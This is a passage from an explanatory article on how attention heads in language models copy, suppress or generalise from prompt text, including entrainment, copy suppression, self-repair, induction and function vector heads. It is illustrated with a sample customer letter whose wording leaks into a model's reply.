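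Another of Liu and Chu's measures, distraction, rose with model size. They calculate it like entrainment, but for a sentence that is not in the prompt. It can be positive or negative, so the word doesn't always mean harm here. When the prompt contained an opinion statement, the log-probability of a statement that answered the question rose by 0.06 per token in the smallest Qwen3 model and by 0.27 in the largest. For statements that neither appeared in the prompt nor matched the question, the gain rose from roughly 0.4–0.6 in the smallest models to 0.8–1.0 in the largest.

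Liu and Chu's explanation is that larger models draw more on the topic and style of the context and less on its exact tokens, though they didn't test this directly. If they are right, a larger model would be a little less likely to repeat "We will make this right by Friday" and more likely to write something similar, which a search for copied strings would miss.

None of these models is close to the size of today's leading systems, and extending the trends to them would be a guess.

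### Finding the heads

Since heads can stand in for one another, Niu and colleagues searched for a whole set at once. They gave each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B a switch and used gradient descent, the method that trains the model itself, to learn which switches to turn off. The model's own weights stayed fixed. In outline, the search minimises

$$\ell(\text{distractor}) - \ell(\text{right answer}) + \lambda s$$

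where $\ell$ is a logit, the distractor is the tracked token from the context, *s* reflects how many heads are off, and $\lambda$ sets the price of each one. They learned the switches on 80% of the examples for each kind of fact and reported results on examples that the search hadn't used.

For questions about capital cities, the search chose 36 heads, or 3.5% of the total. For other kinds of fact it chose between 30 and 110. With the 36 heads set to zero, the context barely raised the distractor's logit, which was 8.01 instead of 12.99. The distractor's average rank among all possible next tokens dropped from about 38th to 1,290th. The right answer ranked first with or without the context and with or without the heads, so switching off the heads didn't correct any answers on this test.

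Other abilities seemed to decline only slightly. Accuracy on the first ten subjects of MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for language models, went from 56.3% to 55.5%, and scores on few-shot spelling correction and translation fell by up to about 3 points. Niu and colleagues mostly counted an answer as right if it was among the model's top three or top ten tokens. When they counted only the top token, accuracy at naming a landmark's country fell from 72% to 54.5%, while accuracy at naming a country's language rose from 37% to 60.3%. They consider this stricter count unreliable because many questions have several good answers (an apple can be red or green), but a user who gets only one answer might still notice the difference.

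The set of heads is also not unique. Niu and colleagues ran the capital-city search five more times and got sets of 60 to 96 heads. Any two sets shared between 32% and 55% of the heads that appeared in either, compared with 3 to 5% expected by chance. A model's "entrainment heads" are best understood as one of several sets that work.

### Are the heads specific to one kind of fact?

Niu and colleagues concluded that the heads are mostly specific to one kind of fact, because each kind led to a different set. Zheng and Shi disagree in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026). They searched the same model on 19 kinds of relation, from capitals to parts of objects, and kept the top 80 heads from each search for their main tests. They also ran a search on a mixture of all 19.

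Their score is the share of the right answer's lost lead that switching off the heads restores. If a distractor cuts that lead from 8 points to 4, and switching off the heads brings it back to 7, the score is 0.75, because 3 of the 4 lost points have returned. A score above 1 means that the right answer ended up further ahead than it was without the distractor. The mixed set scored 1.46 on average, and sets they had searched for using the tested relation itself scored 1.40. Randomly chosen heads scored below zero.

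Of the 80 heads in the mixed set, 75 also appeared in at least one single-relation set. Heads that rarely appeared had almost no effect, with a score of 0.08. Heads for one relation still worked best on that relation, and somewhat better on similar relations than on distant ones. Zheng and Shi therefore describe a shared core of heads with additions for each relation. They found the same pattern in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

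The results of the other two searches mostly fit this. When Niu and colleagues switched off their 36 capital-city heads, the right answer's lead grew for all 14 other kinds of fact they tested. For a country's largest city, it grew almost as much as when they switched off the heads found for that relation, but for the colour of fruit it grew much less. Liu and Chu searched six models and defined shared heads as those switched off in at least 8 of 16 single-relation searches. These made up 2 to 4% of each model's heads, and switching them off reduced sentence-level entrainment from 2.02 to 1.11 on average. Switching off the heads found for a single relation reduced it to 0.05.

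The shared heads halved the effect in one study and did as well as the specialised ones in the other. The number of heads probably explains part of this difference. Zheng and Shi's main results come from switching off 80 heads, nearly 8% of the model's heads. With only 40 switched off, the mixed set scored 0.72.

Both studies found that turning off the shared heads reduces accuracy less than turning off the specialised ones. In Liu and Chu's tests, accuracy without any context fell by 2.3 points on average with the shared heads off and by 6.8 with the specialised ones off. The base version of Gemma-2-9B did worse than average with the shared heads off, losing 8.7 points and hardly improving when there was a distracting context. In Zheng and Shi's tests, which counted an answer as right if it was among the top three, accuracy went from 82.9% to 84.1% without the shared heads and to 72.2% without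 the capital-city heads. Their explanation is that a search using one relation also picks up heads that the model needs to recall facts of that kind.

There's also evidence that useless context does harm through other heads. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) ranked the heads in Llama-3.1-8B through which context makes an answer worse when it provides no evidence for that answer. None of the top 20 was among the 36 capital-city heads, and 17 of the 20 are in the last third of the model, compared with 3 of the 36.

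### Could entrainment start a name and induction finish it?

Entrainment and induction could both contribute to copying a name. Entrainment would make the first token more likely even where there is no cue, and induction would then supply the rest. Suppose that "Orla" takes two tokens, "Or" and "la", that the reply opens with "Hello", and that "Or" would have a probability of 0.05% without the sample. Raising its logit by 4 points takes that to about 2.7%. If the model picks "Or", which appears exactly once in the sample, an induction head can raise the probability of "la" to, say, 95%. The full name would then appear in about 25 replies out of 1,000, instead of fewer than one.

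None of these studies tests this hypothesis, but there is some support for each half. In the random contexts, a word's probability rises without any cue, which supports the first half. For the second, *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) found that in Mistral-7B the attention on a token grows with the length of the match before it. Attention more than doubles when the match goes from one token to two, and it rises further at three. This fits the earlier point that a run gets easier to copy as it grows. A direct test would measure the rise for the first token of a name separately from the rise for later ones, and switch off entrainment heads and induction heads in turn.

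The two sets of heads might also overlap. Zheng and Shi's prompts repeat the wording of the question, as in "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", so an induction head could match "is" and promote "Tokyo", and their search might well have selected some induction heads. Scores on the standard induction tests are not reported for the heads found in any of the three searches.

In most of these experiments, the right answer came from the model's training and wasn't in the prompt, so entrainment favoured only the wrong word. The letter to Tomas is different because his complaint, which is in the prompt, contains his name. If entrainment raises "Orla" and "Tomas" equally, the odds between them don't change, and something else has to explain why the model chose "Orla". The obvious candidate is the cue "Dear". Entrainment can have more effect when the prompt lacks information the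 letter needs. Nobody told the model when Harrow Kettles would fix the problem, so "Friday" may have been the only weekday in the prompt.

It's also unclear how well the effect carries over to prompts of realistic length. The experiments used a context of a single word or sentence and scored the next token, a candidate sentence or a short answer. A few-shot prompt can contain thousands of tokens, and entrainment can't favour each of them over all the others. Niu and colleagues, Liu and Chu, and Zheng and Shi did not measure how many words models take from the examples when writing whole letters or reports.

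## What holds copying back?

Induction heads and entrainment heads raise the logits of tokens already in the prompt, but a few other heads lower them. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) worked out what one such head does in GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of the early OpenAI model. When the model is about to repeat a token from the context, the head lowers that token's logit, a behaviour they called copy suppression.

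### How suppression works

Take the unfinished saying "All's fair in love and".

1. Earlier layers predict a token that is already in the context, in this case "love".
2. The head, working at "and", attends to the earlier "love".
3. The head's output lowers the logit of "love", so "war" can come out on top.

Suppose only these two words can follow, and "love" leads by one logit after the first step. Its probability is then $e/(e+1)$, or about 73%. If the head lowers the logit of "love" by 2, the word trails by one logit and its probability falls to about 27%.

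An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the token the model has just read, while a copy-suppression head looks for an earlier occurrence of the token the model is about to write. A copy-suppression head can therefore, in principle, counteract copying from any source, including induction heads and entrainment.

McDougall and colleagues studied where the head matters in web text. After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", for example, it lowers the logit for "Adobe", and the correct next word is "passwords". They sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head improved most, which account for half of its total benefit. In 80% of the sample, all three steps were present: a word from the context was among the model's top ten predictions, the head gave that word its highest or second-highest attention, and the word was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

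### Reading the head from its weights

McDougall and colleagues also calculated from the weights how the head would treat every token in the vocabulary, because sampled text covers only the words that appear in it.

To study the head's output, they assumed that the head attended to a single token and computed the change in every logit. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, the attended token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of", "the" and "this".

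The researchers computed how strongly the head would attend to each token in the vocabulary if the model were clearly predicting one token. For 95.7% of predictions, the highest score went to the predicted token. The match was much weaker when they replaced the prediction with the representation of a token the model had read. This comparison matters because GPT-2 Small uses the same table of numbers to read tokens and to predict them, so a head that only looked for repeats of the current token could also have scored well on the first test.

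Both calculations are idealised, but the first matches the head's behaviour on real text fairly well. When the head put more than 10% of its attention on a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most 78% of the time. The token it suppressed most was often a closely related one, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". So the head seems to suppress a word together with its other forms.

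### What the 76.9% covers

McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does except copy suppression. At each position they kept only what the head took from the 5% of context tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. From each of those, they kept only the part that lowers the token's own logit. They replaced the rest with averages and calculated

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}$$

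Here $D_{\text{kept}}$ is the average distance (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the model's normal output probabilities and its probabilities with the stripped-down head. $D_{\text{removed}}$ is the same distance when an average replaces the head's whole direct output. The distance is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The result on web text was 76.9%.

Copy suppression accounts for about three quarters of this head's direct influence on what GPT-2 Small predicts. That figure doesn't measure how much copying the head prevents, or how much of the model's copy suppression comes from this head.

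McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that the test also doesn't cover when the head acts and how strongly, because the stripped-down head still uses the real head's attention weights. When they instead computed attention from how strongly the model was predicting each token, they recovered only 25% of the effect. Allowing for related words and adding a fitted correction for each token raised this to 61%. Something else in the model's state influences the head, and they could not identify it.

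The result also depends on how the effect is measured. The stripped-down head kept 82% of the full head's net effect on the loss, but only 45% when measured by the size of every change, good or bad. The full head made predictions worse almost as often as it made them better. Ablations of this kind also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, so 76.9% is less far above the baseline than it looks.

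### Why removing a copying head understates what it did

Copy suppression complicates ablation. McDougall and colleagues studied this with a standard test, in which the model completes sentences like "John and Mary were at the shop, and Mary handed the milk to". The right answer is "John", the name that appears once. Three *name mover heads* are mainly responsible for copying "John" to the output. The copy-suppression head and a second one in the next layer then make "John" less likely, because the model is about to repeat it from the context. Researchers had already called these two *negative heads* because they work against the right answer on this task, though too weakly to change the model's top prediction.

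If we ablate the name movers, the negative heads have less to suppress. Take made-up numbers for the lead of "John" over "Mary":

| Heads | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | +3 | 0 |
| Negative heads | −1 | −0.2 |
| Other later heads | 0 | +1.2 |
| Lead of "John" | 2 | 1 |

The lead falls by only 1, although the name movers had been adding 3. This is self-repair, in which later components make up for part of the damage. To measure how much of it a component *c* explains, McDougall and colleagues used

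$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

where $x_c$ and $y_c$ are the component's contributions to the lead before and after the ablation, and the sum runs over all the later components. In the table, the negative heads account for 0.8 out of 2.0, or 40%. The real figure for the two negative heads was 39%.

Much of the rest came from *backup heads*, which attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it. When the name movers are removed, the backup heads attend to the name and copy it. Some self-repair comes from the model rescaling its final state before it computes the logits, not from other heads. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that removing a head often shrinks that state, so the rescaling enlarges what remains.

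It's easy to imagine that the later components notice the damage and react. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they were pushing back all along. They gave four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters statements to judge true or false. In each model, one or two neurons (single units in the feed-forward networks) carried slightly more than half of the verdict. They moved these neurons in steps from their normal value to the value they take on the opposite statement. At each step they measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the verdict, and fitted a straight line:

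$$E(\lambda) = b + \gamma\lambda$$

$E$ is the unit's contribution, and $\lambda$ runs from 1 (normal) to −1 (fully swapped). Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. As the signal from the main neurons weakened, these 52 units opposed the verdict less or supported it more. Lines fitted to three steps predicted two others to within a median of 9% of each unit's range, whereas a component that switched on only after damage would give a flat line with a bend in it.

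Ahmad and colleagues also tried this on the name task in GPT-2 Small, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed a line with a negative slope. This fits copy suppression, since a head that lowers a prediction in proportion to the prediction's strength will lower it less when the prediction weakens. They found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the change in their own task. They studied only one kind of question and a single token of the answer, so their claim to explain self-repair in general needs more tests.

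Ablating a suppressing head has the same problem. When McDougall and colleagues removed the main one, the second often suppressed the token instead. In the ablations described earlier, self-repair could also have made some induction and entrainment heads look less important than they are.

### Other models and larger ones

Some heads in Olsson and colleagues' largest models found the right token but lowered its logit. McDougall and colleagues call these *anti-induction heads*. In several GPT-2 and Pythia models, they found that heads that suppressed repeated random tokens also tended to suppress names in the name task. The main head in GPT-2 Small ranked first on both. Some anti-induction heads may therefore just be copy-suppression heads, which act when the model is predicting a token that appears in its context. Induction heads create that condition when they promote a token.

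In GPT-2 Medium, the weight-based attention test identified two of the three most negative heads on the name task. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists two copy-suppression heads in Pythia-160M, one that suppresses the wrong name and one that suppresses the right name.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026) follow such heads through training in *Copying Before Suppression*. They ran the name task on copies of Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, saved at different points in training. Early on, all three models preferred the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. At its worst point, the smallest model gave the wrong name a probability of 2.4% and the right one 1.2%, and it ranked the right name higher in only 32% of prompts. Its predictions of ordinary text were still improving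 during this period.

Dahiya and Blondin identified heads that copied the repeated name at that stage. Replacing those heads' outputs with averages improved the right name's position at all three model sizes. They also traced the head that most suppresses the wrong name in the finished model. For the smallest model, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* also lists this head as lowering the wrong name. At the worst point in training, the head put less than 1% of its attention on the repeated name, and a thousand steps later it put 85% there.

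Dahiya and Blondin then copied the head's weights from the finished model into the early one, leaving everything else unchanged. This closed 35 to 68% of the gap between the two, depending on model size. In the smallest model, the right name went from 0.75 logits behind the wrong one to 0.85 ahead. An undeveloped suppressing head can therefore be a large part of why a model copies the wrong word. Copying developed before suppression in these models, which fits one of McDougall and colleagues' guesses, that suppression develops to correct crude copying by earlier heads. Dahiya and Blondin do not claim to know why copying develops first.

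For models with several billion parameters, most of the evidence comes from prompts that contradict a known fact. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeated the earlier work on such conflicts in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-6.9B. In both models, the late heads that favoured the fact did so by lowering the logit of the false word in the prompt. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies* (Campregher et al., 2025) concludes that these heads suppress copying in general, because strengthening them can also hold back a correct fact when the prompt contains it. It also cites an experiment in which strengthening such heads in Pythia-1.4B never raised the share of factual answers above 20%.

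This is thin evidence for large models. Most of it concerns heads that lower a particular logit in one narrow task. McDougall and colleagues say they have no mechanistic understanding of suppression in models larger than GPT-2 Small, and none of the later studies repeats their full analysis in a model with billions of parameters. We don't know how much suppression happens in current commercial models, or which heads are responsible.

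### Does leaked text mean that suppression failed?

Even modest suppression could make verbatim copying much less likely. In the earlier table, a 95% chance of copying each token gave a 36% chance of copying 20 in a row. If a suppressing head lowered each copied token's logit by 2, the chance would fall to 72% per token and about 0.1% for the whole run. If the software always takes the most probable token, though, it copies the whole run in both cases, since 72% is still more than half.

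None of the researchers above tested whether a failure of suppression explains the reuse of sample outputs. Their prompts were single sentences, ordinary web text, random tokens and short factual statements, with no finished example for the model to imitate. Dahiya and Blondin come closest, but their models preferred the wrong name only for a short period early in training.

There are also reasons to doubt that suppression is the main explanation. The letter to Tomas has to repeat some words from the prompt, including his name and "Harrow Kettles", and a general suppressing head would make those less likely too. It would favor "Tomas" over "Orla" only if the model was predicting "Orla" more strongly, so that "Orla" lost more. The promise "We will make this right by Friday" is mostly common words, and in GPT-2 Small "this" was among the words the head suppressed least. A head like that might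 change "Friday" and leave the rest alone.

A model can also avoid a repeat because its induction heads never promote one. In *France or Spain or Germany or France*, Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald (2026) gave models a sentence about a philosophy programme "in France or Spain" and a mathematics programme "in Germany or France", then had them complete "She will go to France or Spain, or perhaps to Germany or". Most repeated "France", which makes sense because the second "France" refers to a different programme. After a plain list of the same countries, the repeat would be redundant. The larger models avoided it, while Pythia-70M often wrote "Germany" again.

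In Llama-2-7B, nine strong induction heads attended to the last "France" in the first case but not in the second. Boguraev and colleagues interpreted this as selective suppression of the induction heads. But their plain list never contains "Germany or", so the heads had no match for that phrase, and ordinary prefix matching would produce the same pattern. The researchers did not examine any heads that might do the suppressing.

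A direct test would use a prompt with a sample letter and compare the replies that leak "Orla" with those that don't. If suppression had failed, the suppressing heads should attend less to "Orla" in the leaking replies, or lower its logit by less, while earlier layers promoted it about as strongly in both groups. If earlier layers promoted it more strongly in the leaking replies, the cause would be whatever promotes copying, such as induction heads, entrainment heads or repetition neurons (single units that make repeats more likely). Researchers could then strengthen the suppressing heads and count the leaks again. They would also have to count how often the reply left out "Tomas", since Campregher and colleagues found that stronger suppression can suppress correct words as well.

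## Do models copy tokens, copy meanings or infer the task?

Induction, entrainment and copy suppression all change the logits of particular tokens that appear in the prompt. An induction head could copy "by Friday" from Orla's letter into the reply to Tomas. But a model could also make the same promise in new words, or follow the letter's pattern without repeating any of its phrases.

A sample output can pass on its tokens, the meanings of its words and the task it illustrates. Researchers have linked each of these to a different kind of attention head. The replies in this table are invented:

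| What the sample passes on | Heads that carry it | Possible line in the reply to Tomas |
|---|---|---|
| Its tokens | Token induction heads | "We will make this right by Friday." |
| The meanings of its words | Concept induction heads | "We'll fix the problem before the weekend." |
| The task | Function vector heads | "A replacement kettle is on its way." |

### Two routes for copying a word

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) argue that models copy text by two routes in parallel. Token induction heads, the kind described so far, copy one token at a time. Concept induction heads copy a whole word or name at once, even if it takes several tokens. The idea comes from research on reading, which holds that people can either sound out a word or recognise it whole. One patient who could no longer sound words out after a brain injury read "canary" as "parrot".

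To find concept heads, they looked for heads that help with a token further ahead than the next one. Their illustration is "waxwing", which takes three tokens, "w", "ax" and "wing":

1. The prompt contains a run of random tokens and then "waxwing". On the next line the same random tokens return, and the prompt stops after "w".
2. A scrambled copy of the prompt has different random tokens throughout its first half, so it contains no "waxwing" to copy.
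3. The researchers save one head's output from the intact prompt, at the last random token before the second "w", and patch it into the same place in the scrambled prompt.
4. They measure how much this raises the probability of "ax" as the token after "w".

If the head carried only the next token, it would promote "w", which is already in the prompt. A rise for "ax" suggests that it carried the whole word. The concept copying score of a head *h* is the average rise:

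$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\big[P_h(c_2) - P(c_2)\big]$$

Here *C* is a set of 1,024 names and phrases, $c_2$ is the second token of each, $P$ is its probability in the scrambled prompt, and $P_h$ is its probability after patching. The token copying score replaces the word with random tokens and measures the rise in probability of the next token.

A single head has little effect by itself. The top concept head in Llama-2-7b raised the probability of the second token by about 0.1 percentage points, roughly ten times as much as the second-ranked head did. So the scores can rank heads but don't show how much copying each one does in normal use.

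The two rankings had few heads in common. Concept heads also seem to carry meaningful units rather than arbitrary runs of tokens. With random sequences, no head raised the probability of the token after next by more than a third of the largest rise seen with names.

The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens. Suppose a text contains "the windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", and the model has just written "the" again. In Llama-2-7b, the top token heads attend to "window", the next token. The top concept heads attend to "ane", the end of the word, where earlier research found that models tend to store a word's meaning. A few heads attend to both.

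### What happens without one of the routes

Feucht and colleagues then ablated the top heads of each kind. The models saw a numbered list of ten words, followed by a second list that gave, for example, the English translation of each. The second list stopped at number ten, and the model had to supply the last word. Other versions asked for synonyms, antonyms, capitalised words or exact copies, and one used nonsense made of random tokens. There were 1,024 prompts per task, and an answer counted as right if its first token was right. Llama-2-7b gave the clearest results:

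| Task | Without the top token heads | Without the top concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense | Fails | Little change |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Little change | Accuracy falls |
| Copying or capitalising English words | Little change | Little change |

Models can copy an English word through either its tokens or its meaning, so removing one of these routes did little harm. Nonsense has no meaning to copy, so models can copy it only through its tokens.

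Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, although removing concept heads from OLMo also damaged its copying of nonsense. The results for Pythia-6.9b were less clear, because removing its token heads also hurt translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation, but suggest that Pythia's two kinds of head may not have fully separated because it was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, while the other models were trained on at least 2 trillion. The separation was also weaker for single-token words, as expected if a token head can copy such a word whole.

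The researchers also gave Llama-2-7b a long sentence twice, and the intact model repeated it exactly. With 32 token induction heads removed, about 3% of its heads, the model paraphrased the sentence. It dropped the phrase "not without pleasure", changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines", and turned "in many cases" into "many times". Llama-3-8b, asked to copy a short Python loop, wrote different code that did the same thing.

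These are single examples, and Feucht and colleagues chose to remove 32 heads because doing so produced paraphrases without stopping the copying altogether. With 32 heads removed, Pythia added a claim that wasn't in the sentence. With 16 removed and a longer start, it copied almost perfectly.

If the result carries over to sample outputs, a model with weaker token copying might still promise Tomas a repair by Friday, but in different words. Token copying better explains a copied misspelling such as "recieve", since a model that copied only the meaning would probably spell the word correctly.

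### Heads that carry the task

To translate a word, a model needs to know what the word means and which language to write in. Feucht and colleagues found that different heads supply these two pieces of information. When they patched the outputs of 80 concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian translation prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one, Llama-2-7b tended to write the word from the Spanish prompt, but in Chinese.

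Patching function vector heads had the opposite effect. When the researchers moved the heads' outputs from a French–English prompt to a German–Russian one, the model kept the second prompt's word but wrote it in English. This didn't work for every pair of languages, as the same patch from the Spanish–Italian prompt didn't make the model write Italian.

A function vector head carries a compact representation of the task that the examples show. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, identified such heads with a test that Todd and colleagues had introduced. Take a prompt with ten pairs of opposites, such as "hot: cold", followed by a new word:

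1. Run many prompts of this kind and average the head's output.
2. Shuffle the answers among the pairs in each prompt, so that the examples no longer show the task.
3. Replace the head's output in the shuffled prompt with the average, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

If $\bar a_h$ is the average output of head *h* on the intact prompts, $\tilde p$ is a shuffled prompt and *y* is the right answer, the score is

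$$S(h) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\; h \leftarrow \bar a_h) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

Averaging the head's output over many prompts keeps what they have in common and mostly loses the words of any one of them. That is good evidence that the head carries the task and not a particular answer. But in a real prompt with one sample letter, the head's output comes from that letter alone, so it could include details of Orla's case along with the general pattern.

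Yin and Steinhardt also summed the average outputs of the top 2% of these heads and inserted the result into the model about a third of the way through. In most of the 12 models they studied, this restored most of the accuracy that shuffling the answers had removed. Pythia-2.8B was the exception.

### Which heads drive few-shot accuracy?

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, but their evidence for large models was correlational. Researchers have since tested the idea on few-shot tasks and reached conflicting conclusions.

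Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, studied OPT-66B, a Meta model with 66 billion parameters and 4,608 attention heads. They ranked the heads by importance on 14 language tasks and removed the least important first. Average accuracy barely changed until about 70% of the heads were gone. The important heads overlapped with those that scored high on prefix matching, and the least important heads had low prefix-matching scores. But the researchers never removed heads because they were induction heads, so the overlap doesn't show that induction is why those heads mattered.

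Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ran the more direct test. They removed the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and compared this with removing the same number of random heads from the same layers. In one task, the model had to label a string of letters "Foo" if it repeated, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if it was random. With ten examples, accuracy was as follows:

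| Model | All heads | Without top 1% of induction heads | Without 1% of heads at random | Without top 3% of induction heads | Without 3% of heads at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| InternLM2-20B | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |

Guessing would give 50%. On more ordinary tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over a zero-shot prompt. When Llama-3-8B had to judge whether a sentence was subjective, removing the top 1% of induction heads (about ten heads) erased 63.8% of this gain, while removing random heads erased 11.8%. When it had to judge sentiment, removing the top 1% made it less accurate with examples than without them.

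Yin and Steinhardt reached the opposite conclusion in models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They first measured the overlap between the two kinds of head. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% for both induction and function vectors, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15%. The scores still correlated, with a typical top function vector head ranking around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

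To control for the overlap between induction heads and function vector heads, the researchers removed induction heads but spared any in the top 2% for function vectors, and did the reverse when they removed function vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still did serious harm, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, the effects were similar.

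### Why the results differ

The overlap could explain part of the conflict. Without the control, Yin and Steinhardt also found that removing induction heads did more harm than removing random heads, as Crosbie and Shutova did. Some of the heads that Crosbie and Shutova removed may also have been function vector heads.

Crosbie and Shutova's attention-blocking experiment can't separate induction heads from function vector heads. Instead of removing the heads, they only stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier, which is the pattern that defines induction. On the letter task, this harmed Llama-3-8B nearly as much as removing the heads did. It harmed InternLM2-20B more than removal did. Blocking the pattern in the top 3% of heads lowered accuracy by 26.9 points, while removing those heads lowered it by 15.6. But the block also stops a head at the final colon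 from attending to the labels after earlier colons, and a function vector head probably needs those labels too. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) found that, among heads sensitive to the labels in the examples, the ones supporting the right answer put 34 to 52% of their attention on those labels.

The tasks also differ. In Crosbie and Shutova's tests, the right answer was a label like "Foo" or "Yes" that appeared in the examples, so a head could supply it by copying. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks are mappings, such as from a country to its capital. The right capital usually isn't in the prompt, so copying usually can't produce it. Induction heads should matter more when the prompt contains the answer, and the results mostly fit this prediction.

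Yin and Steinhardt think their findings differ from earlier ones mainly because the studies used different measures. Olsson and colleagues compared the loss at the 500th and 50th tokens of ordinary text rather than measuring few-shot accuracy. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads hurt the loss measure more than removing function vector heads did, but removing function vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy more. The difference in measures explains the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues but not the one with Crosbie and Shutova, who also measured few-shot accuracy.

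The kind of ablation may matter a little. Both teams replaced a head's output with an average, but Yin and Steinhardt averaged over their task prompts, while Crosbie and Shutova averaged over general English text. An average over task prompts keeps whatever the head does on all of them, such as recognising the format, so it probably does less damage. Yin and Steinhardt got similar results when they used zeros or another head's output, so the kind of ablation is unlikely to be the main cause. It did change a result in Wang's experiments, where, for one type of rule, setting the supporting heads to zero lowered accuracy but replacing them with their averages raised it.

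Wang's study also shows that an ablation can have a small effect because the removed heads were working against each other. The models, three versions of Pythia with up to 1.4 billion parameters, saw four pairs of numbers labelled A or B by a hidden rule and had to label a fifth. Some heads supported the right label and others, which Wang calls cancellers, worked against it. In the smallest model, removing the supporting heads cut the right label's lead by 0.25 logits, removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing both left it about the same. Removing only the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points across six tests. These gains are hard to generalise from because the models were weak at the task. The largest gain took accuracy from 54.6% to 61.4%, and guessing gives about 50%.

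Yin and Steinhardt's comparison also has a weakness, because it gives function vector heads an advantage. They chose those heads by their effect on few-shot answers, which is also what they tested, but they chose induction heads by where they attend on random tokens. They used different tasks for the choice and the test, which reduces the advantage but doesn't remove it. The two teams tested no models in common, and neither applied the overlap control to Llama-3-8B or InternLM2-20B.

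### What the later evidence favours

Newer work mostly supports Yin and Steinhardt on few-shot tasks. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model with two variants trained on the same 100 billion tokens. One variant started with few layers and grew by duplicating them, and the other ran the same block of layers twice. In all three models, removing function vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads. The two variants relied more on induction heads than the ordinary model did, so the relative importance of the two kinds of head also depends on how a model is built.

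For short answers, function vector heads are more likely than induction heads to be the main mechanism, at least when the answer isn't in the prompt. Induction heads probably still matter when the model has to copy a label or recall a sequence exactly, as with the letter lists that Bajaj and colleagues used.

The two mechanisms also seem to be linked during training. Yin and Steinhardt followed seven Pythia models through 143,000 training steps. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function vector heads started with high induction scores that later fell, and no head made the opposite change. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared and kept rising afterwards. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps a model learn the more complex one. Removing function vector heads with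 low induction scores did substantial harm, whereas it should have done little if these heads were instead doing both jobs. Feucht and colleagues similarly found that some of the top concept heads in OLMo-2-7b had first been good at copying tokens.

### Carrying a rule forward

A model can also apply a rule from the examples to produce a token that the prompt doesn't contain. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave models wrong sums such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5" and had them complete "3+3=", where following the examples gives 7 instead of 6. All six models learned to add the extra one, and they did better with more examples. In this test the researchers left out any sum whose answer had already appeared, so the models couldn't get it right by copying.

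Ye and colleagues traced this behaviour in Gemma-2-9B. The circuit looks like the two-step induction circuit, but it carries a change to a number instead of a token:

1. By the "=" in an example, the model has already worked out the ordinary answer, 2. The next token is 3, and previous-token heads record the mismatch there.
2. At the last "=", *function induction heads* attend to the answers in the earlier examples and write "add one" into the residual stream.
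3. Heads in the last two layers combine this with the ordinary answer, 6, and the model writes 7.

Ye and colleagues present these steps as a hypothesis that fits their patching results. To test it, they replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with what the same heads produce when the examples are correct sums. Accuracy on the altered sums fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary answer every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads made almost no difference.

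No single head implements the whole rule. For an input *x*, one head mainly raises the logit of *x* + 1, another lowers the logit of *x* − 1, and another raises the logits of all digits above *x*. Together, they add one. The same six heads also contributed when the rule was to add two, to shift a letter along the alphabet, or to pick the multiple-choice letter after the correct one.

The heads were less useful for a rule with conditions. In base 8, the base-10 answer to a two-digit sum may need a correction to neither digit, one digit or both. When only the last digit needed correcting, Gemma-2-9B left the base-10 answer unchanged in 83 of 100 cases. It had apparently learned to add a bit more, but not when to do so.

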